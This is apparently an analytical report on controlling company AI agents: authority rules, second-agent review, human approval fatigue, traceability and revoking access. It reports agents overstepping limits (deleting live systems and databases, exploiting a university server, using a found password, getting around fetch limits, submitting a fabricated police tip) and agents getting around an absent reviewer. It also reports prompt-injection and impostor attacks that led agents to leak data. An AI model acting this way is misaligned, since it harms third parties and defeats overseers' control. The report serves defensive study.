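Suppose the agent follows the intersection rule, so for each request it uses only permissions the requester also has. An invoice arrives from a firm called Northgate.

1. Ana asks the agent to set up Northgate as a supplier. The agent reads the invoice, tells her the firm looks genuine and enters its bank details. Ana may add suppliers, so the supplier system accepts the change.
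2. The next day, Ben asks which invoices are due. The agent tells him that Northgate is an approved supplier and that the invoice matches its record.
3. Ben tells the agent to pay. He may approve payments, so the payment system accepts the request.

Two people took part and every check passes, even if the invoice was a forgery containing text that told the agent to vouch for the firm. Ana relied on the agent's opinion and Ben relied on a record the agent had written, so an outsider could get past two honest people by deceiving only the agent.

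The per-item rule would catch this only if the records listed the agent. If they list Ana for the supplier and Ben for the payment, the rule is satisfied because a different person is recorded for each step. If they list the agent for both, the rule blocks this payment, along with every harmless one where the agent helped with both steps.

The control still works only if Ben has evidence about the payment that did not come through the agent. He could ring Northgate on a number he already had, or ask the warehouse whether the goods arrived. Automated checks also need independent evidence. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) points out that an agent can get a wrong verdict from a sound rule by supplying false context, so other components have to confirm the decisive facts. A practical test is whether the payment could go through if only one of Ana, Ben and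 the agent were dishonest or deceived.

The agent can pass this test and still prepare both steps. Nash and Poland describe the RGL250, a hand-held device that financial institutions used to authenticate payment instructions. A clerk typed in the details without logging in. Two officers from separate teams then read the instruction on the device's own screen, and the device produced the code that proved the instruction genuine only after both had approved it. The company did not have to trust the clerk, because the officers were responsible for the accuracy of the entries and could see what they were approving. An agent could do the clerk's job under the same conditions.

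### Needing everyone's authority or anyone's

When a job involves several people, software needs a rule for combining their authority. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, distinguishes two such rules. Under all-of authority, an action needs the authority of every relevant person. For example, a purchase may need the requester's authorisation, a manager's approval and finance to release the money. Under any-of authority, one qualified person is enough, as when any senior clinician may authorise an emergency exception. SARC uses all-of unless the designer explicitly chooses any-of for a type of action and defines who qualifies.

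If the agent treated setting up and paying Northgate as one job for Ana and Ben, any-of authority could let it pay as soon as Ana asked, because Ben is allowed to approve payments. All-of authority would make it wait for Ben. Besanson warns that a system that silently defaults to any-of will act on incomplete authority.

All-of authority has to mean that each required decision comes from the person entitled to make it. Besanson writes it with the same symbol (∩) as the permissions everyone shares, but Ana and Ben share only permission to read revenue, so an agent limited to that could never pay a supplier for them. Even with both decisions, meeting the rule shows only that both people gave their authority, so the forged Northgate invoice would satisfy it.

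### Whether a second agent can be the second person

The company could have one agent add suppliers and another approve payments. Neither would have the combination of permissions the rules forbid, and a count of required participants like the one in *AuthorityLens* would rise from one to two. This protects the company only if the second agent tends to catch what the first gets wrong.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this with 15 small models that made rough estimates of quantities. If r is the correlation between the errors of any two estimates, N estimates are worth

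N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. For different models r was 0.591, so 30 estimates were worth about 1.65. By the same formula, a pair of different models is worth about 1.26 independent estimates. Two answers from the same model, where r was 0.906, are worth about 1.05. Checking a supplier is a different task, so these figures are only a rough guide.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But a single refusal can be enough to stop a payment, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A lone dissenter is often mistaken, though, so giving every model a veto would also hold up many sound payments.

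Song (2026) tested review more directly in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by a fresh session of Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by fresh sessions of Opus 4.6 found 64 (42.7%). Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using a different model. If the two reviews in the mixed pair had missed errors independently of each other, they would have found about 96.

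Even a very different reviewer fails if it relies on the same false information. In *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026), two programs written in different languages agreed on seven published counts from a satellite catalogue. Three of the counts were wrong, one of them more than four times too high, because both programs used the same mistaken definitions. Similarly, Northgate's bank details will match the supplier record because the first agent wrote them there, so the paying agent needs to check them against a source that the first agent cannot change.

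Agents may also help one another get around a check. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, gave agents separate tasks in a shared set of files. Each agent could change its own files but had to go through a reviewer to change another's. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents began changing their own files for their peers, although nobody had told them to cooperate or rewarded them for it. This happened in 58.8% of runs on the main benchmark, across four models, and no agent exceeded its own permissions. In tasks designed to include a trap, 43.7% of these changes harmed a team that was not present, even though a safe alternative always existed.

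Giving the reviewer no power to act can reduce this risk. In *L3M*, a system for running agents (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), one model proposes a risky action and another, which has no tools, judges it. An attacker who deceives only the reviewer gains nothing, but one whose text deceives both models could still succeed.

A second agent also lacks some of Ben's reasons to refuse to help Ana, such as the risk of losing his job, although she can't bribe it either. If one administrator can change both agents' instructions, that person controls both halves of the task. Two agents can still give the company a useful extra check, but they replace the second person only if a different person is responsible for each agent and the agents work from separate evidence.

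### An experiment with four roles

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested dividing duties between programs on one computer. A planner drafts an action, and a gate with fixed rules allows it, refuses it or asks for human approval. An executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor later reviews the log. Each approval covers the exact contents of one file and can be used only once.

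The 313 test cases included 54 ordinary tasks and 117 workable attempts to disguise a dangerous command, for example by writing the path to a protected file in an unusual form. The last set-up adds a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what programs can change.

| Set-up | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs commands directly | 98.3% | 0% |
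| Gate that matches the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and the sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox accounts for the fall from 30.8% to 7.7% and for all six refusals of ordinary tasks. The sandbox limits access but doesn't divide duties, so the experiment supports restricting an agent's access at least as much as it supports separating roles.

The exact approvals dealt with a different attack, in which an agent gets a harmless file approved and then alters it. When the executor checked the file again just before running it, the system blocked 90.3% of such tampering, up from 61.3%. An early version also let agents reuse old approvals, a defect Jing found only by running the attack.

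Jing also told three models to seek approval before doing anything dangerous, but did not enforce the instruction. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks, and GPT-6 Astra let through all 59. These figures, like those for the four roles, count every request for approval as granted, so a careful human approver could have improved both sets of results.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 relevant attacks against the real sandbox, five had an effect. That is a very similar rate, but the simulation had predicted none of those five. The experiment did not cover collusion between agents or the behaviour of human approvers. It also tested only computer commands, and a company would need different rules to detect an agent paying a supplier that it had added itself.

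### When people approve by habit

If a second agent is not enough, the company can require Ben's approval for every payment. But people who receive many requests tend to stop examining them, a habit called approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

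In a more telling experiment from the same article, each of 1,053 paid testers received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual. Anthropic was also promoting the automated check it compared them with.

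That check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. For commands that look dangerous, a person added almost nothing. But a payment to Northgate looks ordinary, and Ben may have information about the company's suppliers that no automated check has. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

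Experience may make reviewers more lenient too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. They approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Improvements in the agents' code may justify some of the rise in approvals. But approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so a general increase in leniency doesn't explain the rise.

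Fewer requests would probably help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users can judge a plan, and they see plans less often than individual requests.

### What an approver needs to see

Some approval requests give even a careful person no basis for judgment. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found uninformative approvals in 31. One request to run a setup script looked routine, but approving it allowed any code in the script to run.

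In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied what information helps people judge whether an agent's request is safe. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Injected text leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the auditor is an approved recipient. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with 20 volunteers for each of the four types of display.

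| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may also have helped, but with so few participants the true effect could be zero. Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they would probably do worse at work, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe.

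The information also has to come from something other than the agent. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval itself and the approval is tied to exactly the action that follows. In their example, an agent emails a report to the user's boss and secretly copies in an attacker. All 15 language models tested as approvers approved the email when they saw the agent's own description, and all 15 refused when separate software displayed the real recipients. The experiment involved no people, but a person who saw only the agent's description could not have noticed the extra recipient either.

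For the Northgate payment, the payment system should therefore show Ben the account that will receive the money. It should add that the agent entered the account yesterday, at Ana's request, from an emailed invoice, and that nobody has confirmed it with the firm. His approval should cover only that account and amount, and he should give it somewhere the agent cannot click for him. He would probably read two such notices a week, but probably not fifty a day.

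## What agents do with access they were not meant to use

An agent that can pay a fake supplier does no damage unless it makes the payment, so the harm from excess access depends partly on how agents use it. Companies and researchers have documented enough cases since 2025 to give a rough idea of what agents do.

The cases differ in what went wrong. In some, an agent follows text from a person with no authority over it. In others, it takes a step nobody requested, usually to finish a task. An agent can also stay within its instructions and still go wrong because the instructions are flawed. The cause matters because better instructions won't stop outsiders from sending the agent text, and filtering that text won't stop the agent from taking steps nobody requested.

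### Text from people with no authority

GitHub hosts both public and private code repositories, and people report problems with a public one by posting an "issue" there. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs found that a malicious issue could lead a developer's agent to disclose the developer's private repositories, according to BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025). The agent used the developer's own access to read files that the person who posted the issue could not. BeyondMachines advises developers to give an agent access to only the repositories it needs.

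Levi, in *GitLost*, described a similar attack in 2026 on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product that adds an AI agent to automated jobs. An outsider posted an issue in an organisation's public repository, and the agent then read one of the organisation's private repositories and pasted the contents into a public comment. This time the access evidently belonged to the automated job, not to a particular developer. Levi works for Noma Security, which sells protection for agents. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports Noma's opinion that no change to the code can fix the flaw, and adds that GitHub had not documented it. Noma may be right that text like this issue will continue to mislead agents, but an organisation can prevent this leak by giving the job no access to private repositories.

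Both attacks were demonstrations by security firms, so they establish that the leak is possible but not how often it happens.

### Twenty people trying to break six agents

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran a broader test, described in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, files and scheduled jobs. Each agent had its own virtual machine, access to email and the chat service Discord, and an owner who controlled its settings. Two agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

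The agents did most of what people other than their owners asked. A researcher who claimed to be short of time got an agent called Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a Social Security number but later disclosed it, along with bank and medical details, when it passed on a complete email. The researchers had invented and planted these details. In both cases the agent used access it had for its owner's work to share emails from a mailbox that the person asking could not have opened alone.

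Ash also destroyed part of its owner's set-up. A researcher had given it a fictional password to keep secret and wanted the email containing the password deleted. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it proposed resetting the whole account, and she approved twice. It wiped its local email software and reported that the secret was gone, but its owner, Chris, could still see the message in the online mailbox and had to reinstall the software by hand.

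In the most serious case, a researcher pretended to be Chris in a new private channel. The agent, Ash, accepted the false identity, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the researcher administrative control.

Other attempts failed. Ash had rejected the same impostor in a shared channel, where it noticed that the account's name had changed but its permanent Discord number had not. Two agents refused to hand over their configuration files. One of them, Doug, also refused to arrange a meeting with its owner, but revealed his private email address while refusing. A researcher who exploited Ash's earlier breach of privacy got it to remove names from its memory and agree to leave the server, but it would not delete the whole memory file.

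Shapira and colleagues were looking for counterexamples and did not try to estimate how often agents fail. They also gave the agents unrestricted command-line access, sometimes with administrator rights, and let several people use each agent, which OpenClaw advises against. A company with ordinary controls should see fewer failures of this kind. But many companies also let several people use one agent, and Ash accepted the impostor, which is a good reason not to let the model decide who its owner is.

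### Steps that nobody asked for

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* retells the Financial Times's account of a 13-hour outage that hit a service of Amazon's cloud division in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, make changes by itself, and it chose to delete a system and build it again. The tool had an operator's permissions, and no second person had to approve what it did.

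Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was "user error", not AI. The interruption affected one service, which shows customers their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which it argued could have caused the same trouble with any tool or with none. The Stack also quotes an explanation that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

Amazon has a point about the permissions, since the agent had a person's access and the engineer could have deleted the system alone. But the permissions only made the deletion possible, and Amazon's reply does not address whether the tool chose it. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and that the results were "entirely foreseeable". Amazon now requires peer review for access to live systems, which would help whether an engineer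 or an agent made the bad decision. The Stack notes that Amazon has not explained who counts as a peer.

In July 2025, software investor Jason Lemkin was using Replit, a product that builds applications from instructions in ordinary language, when its agent deleted his application's live database. He had told it not to change anything. The database was his, so he could have deleted it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate live databases from those used in development. The PocketOS agent also deleted a live database without being asked, but it used an unrelated key it had found.

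Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds a group of cases from the company's own work, which Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* goes through one by one:

- Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. It exploited a flaw in the software to run commands on the university's server and finished its calculations there. It used no credential, and the people running the evaluation had no more right to run those commands than it had.
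- Claude Mythos 5 twice obtained public records that are normally available only for a fee. In an evaluation, it used tokens that a local government's property map sends to visitors' browsers. While working for an Anthropic researcher, it used a token that a state agency's dashboard gives to every visitor. The researcher could have got the same token, but was not entitled to the data without paying.
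- Several models used link-shortening services to get around a limit on the tool that Anthropic gives them for fetching web pages. The limit applied to the models and not to the staff directing them.
- An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or it closed the copy by accident. In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page. No credential was involved, and a person could have sent the forms by hand.

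The last two cases look more like mistakes than initiative. Anthropic describes most of the rest as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal, but it has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. It is also fixing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions.

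SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes an earlier and worse case. During a hacking exercise in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the machine it was supposed to attack, then tried eight times to end the task and couldn't. It then came across a machine that belonged to an unrelated organisation. A file there contained one of the organisation's passwords, which nobody at Anthropic had any right to use. Claude used the password to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and viewed one person's personal information.

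According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The model considered that the machine might belong to an outsider in only 1% of its reasoning blocks. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it described the machine as a target built for the exercise 79% of the time, and as a real machine that was still part of the exercise the other 21%. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about three similar ones with later models, because this model had tried to stop. It would be unwise to rely on any agent to respect other people's property when it has wrongly been told that none is within reach.

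These agents mostly overstepped to finish what somebody had asked for. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" only for cases where a model pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions, for example to protect another model. Anthropic's case studies are simulations, and none of the incidents above clearly fits that description.

### A bad request carried out

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an evaluation that required it to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, writing that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, 2026).

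Claude submitted a fabricated tip about a homicide through a website. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Claude needed no credential, and whoever set the task could have sent the same tip. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The police still objected because the tip was fabricated and appeared to come from a witness, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

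None of the three views would have prevented this. The person directing the agent could have done everything it did, the agent had no special access of its own, and its task was to use whatever page came up. Anthropic could have prevented it by using copies of web pages instead of live ones, or by having a person approve each submission.

### How often the agent exceeded the person directing it

In the table, the person directing the agent is the one whose request it was carrying out. If the only request came from an outsider, the outsider counts as that person. The last column names the view whose limit would most directly have prevented the outcome.

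| Case | Credential or access used | Exceeded the person directing it | View supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub issue, 2025 | The developer's | No | Task |
| GitHub workflow, 2026 | The automated job's | Yes | Requester |
| Ash and Jarvis disclose emails | The agents' mail access | Yes | Requester |
| Ash wipes its email software | Ash's control of its machine | Yes | Requester |
| Impostor takes over Ash | Ash's control of its machine | Yes | Requester |
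| Kiro | The engineer's role | No | Task |
| Replit | The application's database access | No | Task |
| PocketOS | A key the agent found | Unclear | Task |
| University server | None | Yes | Task |
| Records sold for a fee (two cases) | Tokens sent to visitors | Yes | Task |
| Shortened links | None | No | Task |
| Government form and repeated submissions | None | No | Task |
| Opus 4.6 in the hacking exercise | The victim's password | Yes | Task |
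| Philadelphia tip | None | No | None |

The agent exceeded the access of the person directing it in seven of the 14 rows and stayed within it in six. PocketOS could count as either, depending on whether the person at the keyboard was entitled to use the key.

This near-even split depends heavily on counting outsiders as the people in charge. All four rows that support the requester view involve someone who should not have been able to direct the agent at all, and the agents' owners could presumably have done the same things themselves. Agents went further than their owners could in only three rows: the university server, the records sold for a fee and the hacking exercise. In all three, the agent reached something outside the organisation that nobody there could have granted access to.

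So no row clearly shows an agent misusing, on its own initiative, a permission that its organisation had given it but withheld from the person in charge. People usually fear this when they say an agent has more access than its users. The cases give more reason to worry about outsiders who use an agent's access and about agents that misuse a person's own access.

The intersection rule would have helped with the outsiders, provided the software correctly identified who was asking, which Ash failed to do with the impostor. The rule would not have stopped Kiro, because the engineer had the same permission.

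Limits set by the task do best in the table, partly because of hindsight. Kiro's power to delete a system looks unnecessary now, but before the outage an administrator might have thought that fixing a fault could require it. For the university and the hacking victim, the limit would also have had to cover which machines the agent could contact, since Anthropic does not control permissions on other people's servers.

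No row directly supports the view that an agent may hold access of its own, but the evidence is biased against that view because nobody writes an incident report when an agent uses its own access to do something useful. The Kiro case gives the view some indirect support, since an agent with its own narrow role could have done less damage than one using the engineer's role.

### What the published cases leave out

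The table lists only incidents that became public, and each source had a reason to publish them or play them down. Security firms advertise flaws that their products address. Amazon explained the December outage in reply to a newspaper, and called the report of a second outage in its cloud division "entirely false". Six of the 14 rows come from Anthropic's own disclosures, which probably reflects how much Anthropic searches and publishes rather than how Claude compares with other models. Search Engine Journal notes that Anthropic's October report doesn't measure how often agents behave this way elsewhere. It also cites Anthropic as saying that public web search tests, which developers use to compare models, run on the live internet by default. Other companies' models have therefore had similar opportunities.

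A company that searches for such incidents can still miss some. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude broke into real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and the Opus 4.6 case turned up only in August, while staff were gathering material for the outside evaluator METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the scan found no other incident as serious. The Philadelphia tip was discovered after 72 days, and the police heard about it more than a week later.

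The incident rate depends heavily on the denominator. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. Four in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but in many of those the model had no chance to reach an outside system. Neither rate measures how likely an agent is to misuse access when it has the opportunity and a reason.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes behaviour closer to ordinary use. According to the summary, Anthropic's monitoring found that the model circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions, or single responses. An agent produces many completions in one task. If it produced 200, up to 2% of tasks could include a circumvention, although the true share could be far lower. A company that runs 1,000 such tasks a day could then have as many as 20 to deal with, most of them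 probably harmless.

Limits that work also get little attention. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations for sandbox escapes. Where it had used its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems it was not supposed to reach. It did find models exploiting sandboxes that staff had set up wrongly. Anthropic also reports that its new safeguards block every case in its October report, but this is a weaker result because it already knew what those cases looked like.

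When an agent works through an employee's role, a company can describe the same event as the agent's decision or the employee's error, and only people with the company's logs can check which is right. In a separate statement about outages at its online shop, Amazon wrote that only one recent incident had involved AI tools, and that its systems had let a team's mistake have "broader impact than it should have". That may well be accurate, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

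## Whether actions can be traced and access withdrawn

After an incident like Amazon's December outage, a company needs to know who made the request, which agent acted and what permission it used. It may also need to stop the agent without stopping everyone else. The agent's credential largely determines how easily the company can do either.

### What the log records

Suppose the company finds that somebody has added a fake supplier. The supplier system's log records the change, but the name listed depends on how the agent logged in.

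| Credential the agent used | Name in the log | Shows who asked | Shows which agent acted | Shows the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's own | Ana | Not reliably | No | Only Ana's general permissions |
| Shared service account | The account | No | No | Only the account's permissions |
| The agent's own account | The agent | No | Yes | Only the agent's permissions |
| Token naming both | Ana and the agent | Yes | Yes | The permissions in the token |

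If the agent uses Ana's credential, the log entry looks the same whether she added the supplier herself, asked the agent to do it or knew nothing about it. NIST warns that agents running commands as a user undermine non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they can't later deny it. If Ana denies adding the supplier, no one can tell from the log whether she is telling the truth.

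Giving an agent its own account is better, but the account name may not show which copy of the agent acted. Otsuka and colleagues point out that one agent configuration can run as thousands of copies at once. To find the copy that went wrong, an investigator also needs an identifier for the individual run.

Even a token with both names doesn't show what Ana asked for. She may have told the agent to add a real firm, and a forged email may then have led it to add a fake one. The entry would be identical if she had asked for the fake firm. To tell the difference, an investigator needs a record of her request and of what the agent read, with a reference number that links the record to the entry in the supplier system. The agent must not be able to edit this record.

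Companies seem to overestimate how much they can trace. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 84% of 1,100 surveyed IT and security decision-makers claimed they could see how their AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

### Pluto's tests of Claude Tag

In channels, Claude Tag uses its own accounts, so the systems it calls record Claude rather than the person who asked. Anthropic keeps separate records that can show who asked. In July 2026 Pluto Security, which sells a security platform for workplace AI, tested these records in a live Slack workspace. When Claude tried to reach a website that the settings didn't allow, the network log recorded the blocked attempt with the Slack user, channel and thread.

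But the downloadable version of that log omits Git traffic, which carries code, and MCP traffic, which carries calls to many of Claude's tools. Pluto had Claude post an issue on GitHub and found no sign of it in the log for that hour or the hours around it. Pluto's claim that such actions "leave no trace" is true only of this log. An investigator could look up the action in GitHub's own records, which name Claude, and then search Slack for the thread where someone requested it.

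Scheduled work is harder to trace. Pluto set up a daily routine with one sentence, and Claude didn't ask for approval. The routine posted its results through MCP, so they didn't appear in the network log. The administrators' page listing scheduled work showed the routine's timing and instructions but not who created it.

Anthropic discloses on the download page that the log leaves out Git and MCP. Pluto says none of its findings involved bypassing a control that was supposed to hold. It mentions no reply from Anthropic and no fix.

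### Switching an agent off

The same four credentials differ in how much else stops when the company withdraws them.

| Credential | What the company withdraws | Who else is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's password or personal key | The password or key | Ana, and any other program that uses it |
| Shared service account | The account | Everyone and everything that uses it |
| The agent's own account | The account | Everyone who relies on that agent |
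| Token naming Ana and the agent | The token, and the agent's right to get another | Nobody, if other requesters have their own tokens |

If an agent has Ana's password, the company can't lock it out without also locking her out until she gets a new one. If Ana connected the agent through OAuth instead, the company can revoke the agent's token and leave her login alone. If the agent has its own account, the company can cut off its access by disabling that account, provided that every system the agent uses relies on it. None of these measures stops an agent that has found another key, as the one at PocketOS had.

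An agent's access can also outlast the person responsible for it. A Claude Tag routine, which uses the channel's access, keeps running after its creator leaves the organisation. According to Pluto, it stops only if someone removes the creator from the channel. Otherwise, any member of the channel can find the routine and turn it off, but no particular person is responsible for doing so. When people leave, the organisation would have to check their routines as well as their accounts, and ask a colleague to take over any routines it wants to keep.

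### Work that carries on after a stop

Withdrawing a credential doesn't necessarily stop work that an agent has already started. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example:

1. An agent places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service.
2. The company cancels the task and receives a confirmation. It revokes the agent's token and sees that the agent's program has stopped.
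3. A worker program somewhere else picks up the message and completes the reservation.

Every report the company received was accurate. But the queue had accepted the message before the company stopped the agent, and the worker didn't need the revoked token to process it.

Stopping an orchestrator doesn't automatically stop its sub-agents, because they may run as separate programs with their own credentials. Zhou and Zhang note that a sub-agent can also continue with an old plan after its supervisor has changed to a new one.

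The software for building agents gives operators only partial help in stopping them. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested the stop controls of six toolkits. In three of them, work continued past its time limit and still took effect. A fourth, CrewAI, reported the timeout only after the work had finished. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls that several toolkits and protocols give operators. A2A, a protocol that agents use to communicate, has no command to cancel all tasks at once and doesn't guarantee that cancelling a single task will succeed. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received their messages keep working after the operator cancels the job.

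Zhu and Wang would place the final check at the service that carries out the action. To withdraw a grant of access, the company first stops issuing new authority under it. Each service then blocks further actions that depend on the grant, and the company accounts for messages still in transit. The result is one of three verdicts: the grant can no longer have any effect, it still can, or nobody can tell. If a service doesn't respond, the verdict is that nobody can tell.

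In their tests, a scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the grant. The receiving end refused the action in two runs that also blocked the grant there. The tests were small and used no real outside services. The method can't confirm that an action has stopped at a service that offers no way to check or block pending work, and it can't undo anything that happened before the block.

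### Withdrawing one delegation and keeping another

A sub-agent may work for several agents at once. Suppose Ana's agent and Ben's agent both use a research agent to check firms against public registers, and the research agent passes foreign documents to a translation agent. The company then decides to stop Ana's agent from using the research agent. If the software shuts down both the research agent and the translation agent, Ben's work stops too.

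Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define who should lose access. Let G be a diagram of all the delegations, and let reach(G) be the set of agents with at least one unbroken chain of delegation from a trusted starting point, such as a person. If the company withdraws delegation e, the agents that should lose their authority are

reach(G) − reach(G without e).

These are the agents that had a valid chain before but not afterwards. The example has no such agents, because the research and translation agents both still have a chain through Ben's agent.

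Software can also withdraw too little authority. If the translation agent belongs to another company and its authority comes only through the withdrawn delegation, it should lose that authority. A system that checks only its own company's agents would fail to revoke it.

A subtler error can occur when several delegations are withdrawn together. Suppose the company cuts off both Ana's agent and Ben's agent from the research agent, and the software calculates the effect of each change separately. Each calculation still includes the other delegation, so the research agent keeps its authority even though no chain is left. In random diagrams, calculating the changes separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. Removing all the withdrawn delegations first and then doing one calculation avoids this error.

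Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each. Across 1,960 withdrawals, shutting down the whole branch cut off the right agents 35.7% of the time, and stopping at the organisation's boundary did so 49.0% of the time. VERA was always right, but only because the study used VERA's own definition as the standard. A more informative result is that 13 of the 25 combinations contained an agent with more than one source of authority. That share could be quite different in real companies, because the researchers chose the workflows.

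VERA assumes that one valid delegation is enough. If the company requires both Ana's and Ben's authority for a job, losing either should stop it, but the formula would still treat the job as authorized. VERA also doesn't notify agents of a withdrawal, so an agent elsewhere may keep working until it receives notice. If the research agent keeps its access for Ben, it must also stop whatever it was doing for Ana's agent, or it could finish the cancelled work with Ben's authority.

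### Reviewing access that no employee has

A manager reviewing Ben's access can compare it with that of other people who approve payments. An agent that reads both revenue figures and source code has no such peers, so the reviewer needs something else to compare its access with.

An organization could write down what each agent is for. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) recommends that every agent have a named sponsor and a defined mandate. Bradshaw imagines a team that saves time by connecting a purchasing agent through an existing service account. The agent is supposed to sort purchase requests and place orders, but two weeks later auditors find that it has also renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. With a mandate and a sponsor, a reviewer could have seen at the start that placing orders doesn't require changing bank details, and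 would have known whom to ask about it.

A reviewer can also check which permissions the agent has used, or which ones its tasks need. Zhou and Zhang describe one system that chooses permissions to cover an agent's proposed plan, and another that replays tasks to find actions the tasks didn't require. They add that a review should cover the unauthorised things an agent could still do, as well as what it has done.

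These comparisons can give different answers. Suppose the company has an agent for investigating changes in revenue, and its mandate covers reading the figures and the source code. It can also deploy code, which it has done twice, and approve payments, which it has never done. A review of past use would flag only the permission to approve payments. Comparing the agent's access with its mandate would flag both permissions, and would probably reveal that the agent has been releasing its own corrections without Chloe. If the agent could also add suppliers, checking what it could still do would reveal the forbidden combination of adding suppliers and approving payments, even if it had never done either.

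Many companies have no clear mandate to use. In the survey that Zorz reports, only a quarter of respondents named defining an agent's permissions as one of their two main controls, making it the least common choice. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that companies put off restricting a new agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". He thinks the business leader who approved the agent's use should answer for what it does, while the head of security decides what it can access and how quickly somebody can stop it. This division makes sense for an agent that works across departments, though the people responsible for each system would still need to confirm the agent's access to it.

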